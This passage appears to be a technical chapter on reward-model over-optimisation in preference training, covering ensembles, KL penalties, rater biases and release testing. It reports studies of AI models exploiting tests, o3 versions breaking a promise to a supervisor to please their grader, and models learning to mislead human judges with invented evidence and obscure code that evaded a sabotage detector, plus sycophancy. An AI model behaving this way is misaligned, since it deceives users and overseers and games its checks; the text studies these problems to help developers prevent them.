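Optimisation runs out of information to use at about ln(pM) nats. Doubling the number of comparisons raises this limit by only about 0.7 nats.

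To test the rule, the team used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained Qwen3 reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its preferences. For each trained model, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 samples. With the smallest model, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. The rule also held, with a slightly looser fit, when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

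The gain grows slowly as comparisons are added. If it were exactly proportional to √(ln M), 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by 40%. Nobody can measure p for real prompts, so the formula shows how the KL budget should grow with the data but not how large it should be. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and a mathematical stand-in for reinforcement learning, and have not yet tested human labels or actual policy training.

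In the pupil's case, more comparisons from the same raters would only confirm C's lead over A. Giving raters better instructions, or using raters who check the facts and know what suits a child, would help more than a larger sample.

### Ensembles

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models that score the same answer. If their errors differ, a policy that exploits one model's errors may still score poorly on the others. Suppose five models give a strange answer scores of 2.0, 0.1, 0, 0 and −0.1. The mean is 0.4, which still rewards the answer. Taking the minimum gives −0.1, and subtracting half the variance from the mean gives 0.08.

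Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested these three rules with a set-up like Gao's. They trained five 44-million-parameter reward models on identical data, changing only the random seed. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between raters. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, the minimum and the variance penalty prevented over-optimisation completely, but the mean did not when labels were noisy. The final gold reward was up to about 75% higher than with a single model.

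In reinforcement learning, the ensemble's cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not stop it until the team added a KL penalty with β = 0.01. A single reward model needed β = 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. The ensemble therefore helped largely by letting the policy move further from the reference model without over-optimisation.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic, and their evidence is closer to practice because they used real human preferences. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch with different seeds, then trained five reward models from each. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but two from different pretraining runs picked different winners from 16 answers more than half the time.

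Ensembles of reward models beat single reward models, and ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs beat those whose members differed only in later training. Developers rarely have five pretrained models, so ensembles of the first kind are expensive to build. They also did not remove errors that all the members shared. Policies trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and the assistants overused stock formats. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that taking the minimum of the members' scores worked less well than the other rules they tried for combining them, so the choice of rule is not settled.

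The difference from Coste and colleagues' results makes sense if random label noise is easier to average out than a preference that most raters share. For example, five reward models fitted to the judgements of the pupil's raters would all rank C first.

Taking the minimum score can also fail. Bradley-Terry scores can shift by a different constant for each prompt, so the minimum may just select the model with the lowest constant. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of each pair's two scores towards zero. For teams that cannot run five full models, *UMM-RM* (2025) lists alternatives that share one network between several scoring layers, train small add-on modules or average the models' parameters. In one comparison it cites, the add-on modules worked better than separate scoring layers.

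### Constraints on the policy

A KL penalty limits how far the policy can move to exploit the reward model's errors, but it does not correct them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the gap between the optimal policies for the gold reward and the learned reward depends on 1/β and the reward model's mean squared error. Halving β therefore requires a more accurate reward model to keep the gap from growing. The proof assumes that the errors average out across possible reward models, so it does not cover a systematic bias like the raters' preference for C.

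Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty was no better than stopping early, and Coste's results with a single model are consistent with that. A penalty strong enough to prevent the decline also removed much of the gain. The KL penalty still has practical advantages, since it applies to every update and needs no gold reward. Gao and colleagues also observed that over-optimisation seemed less severe with PPO's own limit on step size than with an explicit KL penalty, but they could not explain why.

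Developers can also cap the reward for each answer. Kwa and colleagues note that this rules out their catastrophic case, because no single answer can then have an enormous score. If developers instead cap the benefit of a high average reward, a heavy-tailed error can still bring the policy close to that limit with almost no increase in KL divergence. Improving its other answers would then bring little further benefit.

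### Fresh labels

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict the benefit of collecting new comparisons on the policy's latest answers and retraining the reward model. If k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance d, the final gold reward rises by b × d × ln k. In units of b × d, the second round adds 0.69, the third 0.41 and the fourth 0.29.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the experiment with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each of four rounds, they gathered new preferences on 1,000 prompts, trained a reward model and then trained the policy with PPO. In the first round, the gold reward turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even beyond that point. The gains shrank, consistent with the formula, and levelled off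 after about three rounds. Some over-optimisation remained.

Training the reward model on the comparisons from every round worked better than using only the newest comparisons or a fixed-size sample. Combining the reward models from earlier rounds worked less well when they were small, but almost as well when they were larger.

Restarting the policy from the fine-tuned model in each round was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round could not recover once they had badly over-optimised, partly because their answers had lost variety. Wolf and colleagues also tried starting from a blend of the old and new parameters. These policies improved steadily on average, but the worst runs did not recover. A developer who finds a policy over-optimised is therefore better off going back to an earlier version before using the new reward model.

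The labels in this experiment came from a gold model that was right by definition. Human labellers, however, may make the same mistake in every round. Wang and colleagues also warn that a policy and its evaluator can develop the same blind spots when each adapts to the other.

### Stopping in time

Early stopping helps against every mechanism described above, including faulty raters. In the pupil example, a developer who stopped near β = 0.4 would keep nearly all of the possible gain in quality, even though the reward model still ranked C first. Finding that point without relying on the learned reward is difficult.

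The timing of the peak varies too much for a fixed rule. In the earlier example, the formulas give a peak for best-of-n at a few nats, whereas Wolf's small policies were still doing well at 100 nats. Rafailov's DPO runs could peak within the first quarter of a pass through the data, so a team that saved the model only at the end of each pass would miss the best version. Raychev and colleagues rated their policies every ten steps, so they observed both the peak and the fall.

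### Signs to watch during a run

The most informative sign of over-optimisation is the correlation between the learned reward and independent judgements of the same answers. For the ideal policies, as 1/β increases, true quality changes at a rate exactly equal to the covariance between learned reward and true quality over the answers the policy currently gives. Quality therefore peaks when the correlation between them reaches zero. For the pupil's request, the correlation is 0.58 under the reference model, 0.40 at β = 1, 0.05 at β = 0.4 and −0.93 at β = 0.1.

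A developer can estimate this by having people or an unrelated judge grade several current answers to each of a set of prompts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends treating a weaker relationship as an incident if the learned score is rising, even if quality hasn't yet crossed any threshold. In a legal reasoning example from *Better Call Reward* (2026), the training reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 over about 15,000 reward calculations, while the true reward and its rolling correlation with the training reward stayed near zero. This case is clearer than most because the researchers had built the training reward by hand from surface features. The estimate also needs more samples late in training, because the answers vary less. At β = 0.1, only about two in 100 of the pupil's answers are not C.

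Disagreement between reward models is an easier sign of over-optimisation to check because it needs no new judgements. Eisenstein and colleagues found that their reward models agreed less on how to rank a policy's answers as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty and when the models came from different pretraining runs. A team can watch for the same divergence by scoring samples with one or two reward models that play no part in training. Continued agreement is weaker evidence that over-optimisation is absent, since the models may all share the same error.

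Questioning the policy during training may give some warning of over-optimisation. At intervals, Beigi and colleagues showed their coding model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each one solved the problem and whether the tests would accept it. The model could tell the two apart, and describe what the tests missed, before it often exploited them. Versions that answered these questions well while still behaving honestly tended to exploit the tests later. The measure has had little testing outside coding tasks with known weaknesses.

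### Policies that follow the grader

Over-optimisation does not require a policy to represent its reward, since a policy can drift towards C simply because C scores well. But a capable model might also learn to predict what its grader will score highly and act on that prediction. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. The grader can be a reward model, a program or any other process that scores the output. The paper's evidence comes from a run that trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3 for capability, not from preference training, so it concerns reinforcement learning in general.

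The team, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared versions of o3 saved at different points in the run, none of which had received safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that valued honesty, and the other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The team gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A model that ignored its grader would not break the promise more often just because the documents described the grader as rewarding completion.

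| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 points to 78. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions also followed the grader's preferences more on average when these conflicted with those of users or developers. Their behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict did not involve a grader. The trend was stronger in some tests than in others, and the results do not describe the released o3, which had further training.

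Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs through training because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. A policy that aims to satisfy the grader is hard to detect with the checks above. As long as the grader's preferences match the developer's, its answers are as good as those of a policy that aims to do the task well. More varied training prompts may not remove this tendency, because a policy that correctly predicts the grader's preferences will earn a high reward on those prompts too.

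## Rater biases that training enlarges

In the pupil example, over-optimisation began with raters who slightly preferred the wrong correction. Real raters have several similar biases, such as preferring long answers or answers that agree with them. Most of these biases are weak in the comparisons, but preference training can turn a weak bias into the policy's usual behaviour.

### How a slight leaning grows

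The pupil's original raters put the false sentence, B, last, so training against their judgements makes it rarer. Suppose instead that a new group prefers B to either correction in 55% of comparisons, perhaps because many of them share the pupil's belief, and has no preference between A and C. B's reward is then ln(55/45), or 0.20, above the other two. The ideal policy multiplies B's odds by e^(0.20/β), with these results:

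| β | Probability of B |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.34 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 |

At β = 0.1 the multiplier is (55/45)¹⁰, or about 7.4, so the policy now confirms the pupil's mistake three times out of four, even though the raters were almost evenly split.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the general rule. Let g be 1 for an answer with some trait and 0 for an answer without it, and let w be the weight e^(reward/β). The ideal policy's share of answers with the trait is the average of g × w over the reference model's answers, divided by Z, the average of w. Subtracting the original share gives

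change in share = Cov(g, w) / Z

where Cov is the covariance among the reference model's answers. A trait therefore becomes more common exactly when it goes with higher weight among the answers the model already gives. It does not matter whether the trait caused the higher reward. If p is the original share, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of answers with and without the trait, the formula becomes

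change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

For B at β = 0.1, the increase is 0.3 × 0.7 × (7.44 − 1) / 2.93 = 0.46, which raises the share from 0.30 to 0.76.

Because of the factor p(1 − p), training adds little to a trait that the reference model almost never shows. If B had started at 1%, it would have ended at 7%. That is a small absolute increase, but a sevenfold rise in a serious fault would still worry most developers.

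Only the average rewards of the two groups matter under weak optimisation, but a few very high scores can reverse the result under strong optimisation. Suppose every correction scores 0, while 90% of the agreeing answers score −0.2 and the other 10% score 0.5. Agreement scores lower on average, and weak optimisation (β = 1) reduces its share from 30% to 28%. Strong optimisation (β = 0.1) raises it to 87%, nearly all of it from the few high-scoring answers. A developer who finds that corrections score higher on average therefore cannot assume that strong optimisation is safe.

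Best-of-n selection is cruder because it ignores the size of the lead. With four samples and the new group's reward model, it would return B whenever B appeared at all, which is also 76% of the time. It would do the same if the raters had favoured B by only 51 to 49, whereas the ideal policy at β = 0.1 would then return B 39% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues also work out when raters' choices produce such a reward. When the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters, the result depends on the average log-odds of agreement winning, taken over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer, not on the share of pairs in which agreement is more likely to win. A few comparisons in which raters firmly reject a falsehood can therefore outweigh many in which they mildly prefer it. For example, if agreement wins 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 5% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds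 are −0.11 and the reward favours correction.

Shapira and colleagues tested how common the problem is by taking factual questions and adding a wrong suggestion from the user, or having the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then ran best-of-n with an ordinary instruction-tuned model. As n grew, the model endorsed the mistake more often on those prompts and less often on the others, as the theory predicts.

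The model wrote those answers under instructions to agree or to correct, so they may differ from what it would write without those instructions. The result also means that optimisation made the model more truthful on most of the prompts.

### Length, lists and jargon

Raters may prefer elaborate answers, and the reward model may then exaggerate that preference. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to separate the two effects by testing people and models on the same pairs of answers. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, so that both answers in the pair had passed through GPT-4o. They did this for 100 requests per feature and collected three human judgements on each pair.

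The models preferred the answer with a list 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1% of the time. People mostly shared the preference for lists, and reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness, where the models preferred the exaggerated version much more than people did. Averaged over all five features, the correlation between an answer having a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model.

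The four reward models all learned from the same Skywork comparisons. In a sample of 2,500 of these, raters chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one used jargon. The jargon result is close to an even split, and the jargon may have been incidental to whatever made those answers better, but the reward models seem to have learned a definite preference for it anyway. So a bias can grow both when the reward model is fitted and when the policy trains against it.

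To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs. They took comparisons in which neither answer had the feature, rewrote the rejected answer so that it did, and kept the original winner, so the answer with the feature always loses in these pairs. After training on them, the reward model's disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. Its scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

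The same treatment increased disagreement for two features, from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the reward models' original preference for them was no stronger than people's. It is therefore worth measuring how often people prefer a feature before correcting for it. The aim should be to match that rate, unless the developer has decided that the raters are wrong. The team did not train a policy with the corrected reward models, so the benefit to the policy's answers is unknown.

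A length penalty is simpler but worse at telling useful length from padding. Suppose the long correction, C, is 150 tokens longer than the short one, A. Under the original fitted scores, C leads by 0.49, so a penalty of 0.33 per 100 tokens would put them level. The penalty would be the same whether the extra tokens explained why the Wall is too narrow to see or merely repeated the question under a heading. Penalizing only length above some limit, as Amazon did for Rufus-Air, at least leaves ordinary explanations unpenalized. Neither kind of penalty helps with jargon or vagueness, which need not make an answer longer.

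### The taste for the familiar

People tend to like text that is easy to process and resembles what they have read before. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this *typicality bias* and argue that it helps explain why preference training makes a model's answers more alike. They measure how typical an answer is by the probability a pretrained model assigns to it.

The main test used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more probable answer usually had the higher helpfulness rating. When Llama 3.1 405B supplied the probabilities, moving from one standard deviation below the average difference in probability to one above raised an answer's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 percentage points. With another pretrained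 model, the increase was 19 points. Answers with equal correctness ratings can still differ in quality, and the more typical answer may also have been clearer. Still, the effect is large, and it remained when the analysis included all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness.

*Verbalized Sampling* then writes the learned reward as true quality plus α times the log of the answer's reference probability. Putting this into the formula for the ideal policy gives

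ideal(y) ∝ reference(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(true quality/β)

Any positive α raises the exponent above 1, which makes common answers more common even when all answers are equally good. Suppose a request has three equally good one-word answers with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With α = 0.57, the estimate from the Llama model, the first answer's probability rises to 0.66 at β = 0.57 and 0.97 at β = 0.1.

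These numbers exaggerate the effect for longer answers, because the estimate of α uses the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. At β = 0.1, the exponent would be about 1.06 for a 100-token answer, compared with 6.7 for a single token. Typicality bias would still reduce variety, but it probably cannot account for all the variety lost in stories or essays.

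Other evidence also points to several causes. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which instruction fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After preference training, all the answers to a question meant the same thing for 40% to 79% of the questions in one test. Jang and colleagues, however, found that instruction fine-tuning had already narrowed OLMo 2's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) helps reconcile these findings by reporting that fine-tuning on examples can leave a model too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the dataset.

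Sometimes the cause is the training text. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story about a lighthouse and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in one open model's later training data. A developer can delete those stories, but a taste that most raters share is harder to remove. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that the effects of such a taste persist as the preference data grows.

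Users can recover some of the variety without retraining. *Verbalized Sampling* describes a method of the same name, in which the user asks the model for, say, five jokes and the probability of each. In creative writing, this made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one at a time, and the gain was larger for more capable models.

The stated probabilities may contribute little to this. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), asking for many answers without probabilities worked about as well. On simple questions with many possible answers, GPT-4o's coverage after 100 answers was 92.8% when the prompt asked only for a list and 87.2% when it also asked for probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. Most of the benefit seems to come from having the model write several answers together, which lets it avoid repeating itself.

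### Persuasive mistakes

Raters can reward only the quality they can see. If they don't have time to check an answer, they reward one that looks right as much as one that is right, and answers that only look right may be easier for a model to learn to produce. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known correct answers.

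In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The team trained it with PPO against either a general reward model built from Arena votes or one built from human judgements of such arguments. In the second task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs. The team rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people checking programs mostly wrote a few simple tests.

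The team then hired 35 people to judge the arguments and 10 students to judge the programs, with three minutes for each argument and ten for each program. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from before or after preference training. These are the results, in per cent:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, points | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
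|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Actual correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last two columns cover only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so the judges were not simply facing harder problems.

The team read the outputs and found that the original question-answering model often undermined its own wrong answers, for instance by starting to defend one choice and ending with the other. The trained model argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence. For the pupil, an equivalent answer would be a version of B that quotes an invented astronaut. The trained coding model wrote tangled programs that were hard to read, so the students relied on running tests instead. One such program passed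 all the tests its judge wrote, but only 26.8% of the full set. A wrong program from before training had passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the judge's first test.

Wen and colleagues looked for other explanations. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. When the team rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

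The models were small by current standards, and the time limits were tight. The programming reward stood in for raters and included no learned preferences. The misleading outputs were also hard to detect by other means. A method that detects deliberate sabotage from a model's internal activity with near-perfect accuracy did little better than guessing on these outputs.

The most useful precautions make checking easier, such as the search tools that Skywork gave its raters or a thorough set of automatic tests. A developer who reads a few samples from the trained policy and finds them more convincing may be misled in the same way as the judges in this experiment.

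### Where sycophancy comes from

*Sycophancy* means agreeing with or praising the user when the assistant should correct them or express doubt. Researchers agree that assistants do this, but disagree about how much of it comes from the preference comparisons.

Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that raters comparing answers were more likely to prefer one that matched the user's beliefs, after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira and colleagues build on this work by explaining how training would enlarge that preference.

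A study from Meta dated October 2026 doubts that the preference is general. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right is simply correct. They had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer endorsed it, on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On 299 test items, its verdicts on whether agreement was inappropriate matched the human majority 92% of the time. They then applied it to three preference datasets:

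| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% |

The gaps were often largest where agreement was appropriate, at 14.5%, 14.2% and 4.1% for valid factual claims. But raters did not reliably disfavour agreement when the user was wrong. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, one of the cases where agreement does most harm, the gap was 3.4% in the Anthropic data, 23.4% in Arena and −2.3% in Community Alignment.

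The overall leaning in the data is weak, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues say, but its effect on a policy could be larger. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in both the Anthropic and Arena data, and 52% in Community Alignment. The 59% is higher than the 55% that was enough to take B from 0.30 to 0.76. The comparison is rough, because some of those wins reflect better answers and because a good reward model could learn to favour agreement only with valid claims. Shapira's reward models favoured the mistake on 30% to 40% of prompts, which suggests that public reward models learn this distinction imperfectly. The Meta team did not train any models on the three datasets, so the size of the effect is still unknown.

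Users judging advice about their own lives are a different group from paid raters. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants read advice about a quarrel in which most people thought the advice-seeker was wrong. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a model that the researchers had set up either to flatter them or not. In both, participants rated the flattering answers about 9% higher for quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. They were also more convinced that they were right. In the live conversations, the flattering model made participants 10% less willing to make amends than the other model did.

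The paper has since appeared in *Science*. The news site The Decoder reports that the published version covers three experiments and 2,405 participants, and that neither a neutral, machine-like tone nor telling people the advice came from an AI reduced the effect.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Cheng's experiments concern people who have something at stake and receive advice they would be better off without, while Meta's averages include many ordinary requests where the user is right or has nothing to defend. A 9% difference in ratings is also modest, and consistent with a small gap in pooled data. It seems likely that people have no general preference for flattery but do favour agreement in particular situations, and that a reward model can extend this preference to situations where agreement is unwelcome.

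Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as on Arena. Arena's gap for invalid moral claims fits that idea, but its overall gap is smaller than the one in the Anthropic data, and the datasets differ in too many other ways for comparing them to be a proper test. If they are right, this bias adds to the risk of training on users' own reactions, which the withdrawn GPT-4o update already showed.

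Replacing the raters with a judge model does not necessarily help. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, judge models chose the flattering version of an answer 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The Meta team found one way this can happen when they asked a model to write a judge's grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. One of the resulting rubrics rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

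They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama against 20 such rubrics, and against 20 others that played down the same values. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time and the second 36.9%. The gap had grown from 0.3 points at step 10 and was still widening. The team had picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to cause trouble. Among rubrics for randomly chosen values, some raised agreement and others lowered it. A developer can avoid this particular source of inappropriate agreement by reading the rubric.

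The largest effect in the Meta study came from placing a short profile of the user before each request, as many assistants now do, and required no training. Across 14 models, adding a matching one-paragraph profile raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. When 32,000 tokens of unrelated technical conversation separated the profile from the request, the total rise was 2.4 points.

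The 7.0 points are a change in the behaviour of finished models, while the 10.6% is a margin between answers in a dataset. The two have no common scale, so comparing them doesn't show that profiles matter more than preferences. The two explanations are also compatible, because the models in the profile experiment had already been through their developers' training, which may have taught them to use a profile as a guide to what the user wants to hear. The profiles were synthetic and the requests were designed to invite agreement, so the rise could be smaller in everyday use.

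### An agreement penalty and rebalanced data

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the reward that stops training from increasing sycophancy. On prompts where the user holds a false belief, the developer subtracts a penalty from every answer that endorses it:

penalty = β × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if this is negative

For the raters who favoured B by 55 to 45, the penalty at β = 0.1 is 0.1 × ln(7.44), or 0.20. This exactly cancels B's lead and leaves its probability at 0.30. In the earlier example with a few high-scoring agreeing answers, the penalty is zero at β = 1 and 0.27 at β = 0.1, so a developer who changes β must recalculate it. The policy trained with this penalty has the smallest KL divergence from the policy ordinary training would have produced, among all policies that agree with the mistake no more often than the reference model does, so it preserves as much as possible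 of what else the raters taught it.

The penalty only prevents an increase. A developer who thinks the model already confirms the pupil's mistake too often at 30% would need a larger penalty. The method also depends on a program that can tell whether the user is wrong and whether the answer agrees, which is difficult when the user only implies a belief. If the penalty applied to every prompt, it would teach the model to contradict a pupil who correctly says that the Wall is in China. Since the policy trains against this program as well as the reward model, it may learn to agree in ways that the program misses. Shapira and colleagues have not tested their version in training, but they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-n.

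The alternative is to change the comparisons before fitting the reward model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend sorting them by whether the user's claim is valid and how open the user seems to correction, then reweighting the groups where agreement wrongly wins. In the pupil's case, counting each win for a correction 1.22 times would even out a 55 to 45 split in favour of agreement, and a higher weight would make the corrections win. The method requires judging the validity of the user's claim in each comparison, but only once, on fixed data, where people can inspect the judgements. The policy then has no separate detector to exploit during training.

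None of these studies trained a policy on data rebalanced in this way, and the closest evidence is mixed. Movva and colleagues reduced a reward model's bias against refusals by reversing labels, but when Bharadwaj's team added pairs to counter flattery, their reward models moved further from people's preferences. Rebalancing probably works best when it targets cases where the user is wrong, rather than an agreeable tone in general. For assistants with memory, the Meta team also suggests leaving out the user's profile when a request calls for factual correction.

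### The goblins

A reward meant for one setting can also change behaviour in others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a case that began with ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which OpenAI had trained its models to play by rewarding them for doing it well. The reward favoured metaphors about goblins, gremlins and similar creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, it tended to score answers containing these words higher than answers to the same task without them.

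The company first measured the habit after launching GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. The increase did not seem alarming then, but the habit was much more noticeable by GPT-5.4, and a breakdown by personality suggested that the Nerdy personality was the source. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

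The remaining third of the mentions occurred outside the Nerdy style, although the reward had applied only to that style. During training, mentions without the Nerdy instructions had risen by nearly the same proportion as mentions with them. The covariance rule does not predict this. It treats each prompt separately, so a reward on Nerdy prompts should not affect the others. A real model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so a habit learned on some can appear on others.

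Reused outputs then gave the habit a second way to spread. Developers often fine-tune new models on answers from earlier ones, and OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A model that learns from such examples produces more of them, and some of these can enter the next dataset. OpenAI did not measure how much of the spread came from this loop and how much from shared parameters.

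In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward that favoured the creatures, and filtered them out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by the time OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy option. For Codex, its coding assistant, OpenAI resorted to a prompt instruction to suppress mentions of the creatures.

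## Deciding whether the trained model is fit to release

A higher training reward does not show that a model is ready for release, because training pushes the model towards answers that the reward overrates. In the over-optimisation example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.1 raised the learned reward but reduced true quality.

Human judges can repeat the errors in the reward. If the original raters compared answers from these two policies, the fitted scores predict that the worse policy would win 56% of the time, because it gives more of the long corrections those raters liked. Developers therefore need judges with time to check facts, and tests that don't depend on anyone's preferences.

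### Side-by-side comparisons

In a side-by-side test, judges compare the new model's answers with the old model's, shown in random order, without knowing which model wrote which. The prompts should be new to both models, and the judges should not have supplied training data.

Suppose the new model wins 220 of 400 comparisons, or 55%. The standard error is

√(0.55 × 0.45 / 400) ≈ 0.025

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 50% to 60%. The new model is probably better liked, but the difference could be negligible. Halving the width of the interval would take 1,600 comparisons.

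This calculation treats the comparisons as independent. If four people judged each of 100 prompts, and verdicts on the same prompt had a correlation of 0.3, the variance would be 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9 times as large. The interval would then run from 48% to 62%, which includes an even split. A developer with a fixed budget usually learns more from extra prompts than from extra judges per prompt.

A larger gap between two models is easier to establish. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports that outside experts preferred GPT-5 pro to the standard reasoning version 67.8% of the time on over 1,000 prompts. With 1,000 independent comparisons, the 95% confidence interval would be about 65% to 71%. Many researchers leave such intervals out. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark papers, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare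 results.

Even a precise win rate doesn't measure how bad the losses are. A model that gives slightly clearer answers to most requests but dangerous medical advice in response to one in a hundred could still have a high win rate.

### Judge models and public rankings

Judge models can compare far more answers than people can, but they have the same biases in testing as in training, including favouring long and flattering answers. They can also be wrong. OpenAI found that GPT-4o, the default judge in the MultiChallenge test, often scored answers incorrectly, and that a reasoning model did better on the samples OpenAI inspected. Developers can reduce these problems by running each comparison in both orders, choosing a judge that wasn't used in training, and checking a sample of its judgments against careful human ones.

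That human sample also lets a developer correct the measured rate of a fault. Suppose a judge catches 90% of sycophantic answers and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If it flags 6% of a model's answers, the true rate is

(0.06 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 1.2%

so most of the flags are false alarms. As models improve, the judge's own errors make up more of the score.

Answer length needs a separate correction. On HealthBench, where longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. Before this adjustment, GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 with answers averaging 2,313 characters, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.6 with answers averaging 1,764. The adjustment reverses their order, giving GPT-5.5 56.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 57.0. The half-point lead is too small to mean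 much, but it shows that a ranking can depend on the chosen penalty.

On public voting sites such as Arena, people submit real requests and compare unnamed models, but the voters are self-selected, may not check facts, and tend to reward formatting and punish refusals. Arena's style-adjusted rankings remove the estimated effect of length and formatting, but they cannot correct for votes won by convincing falsehoods. Some developers also train reward models on Arena votes, which makes the ranking a less independent test of the models trained with them.

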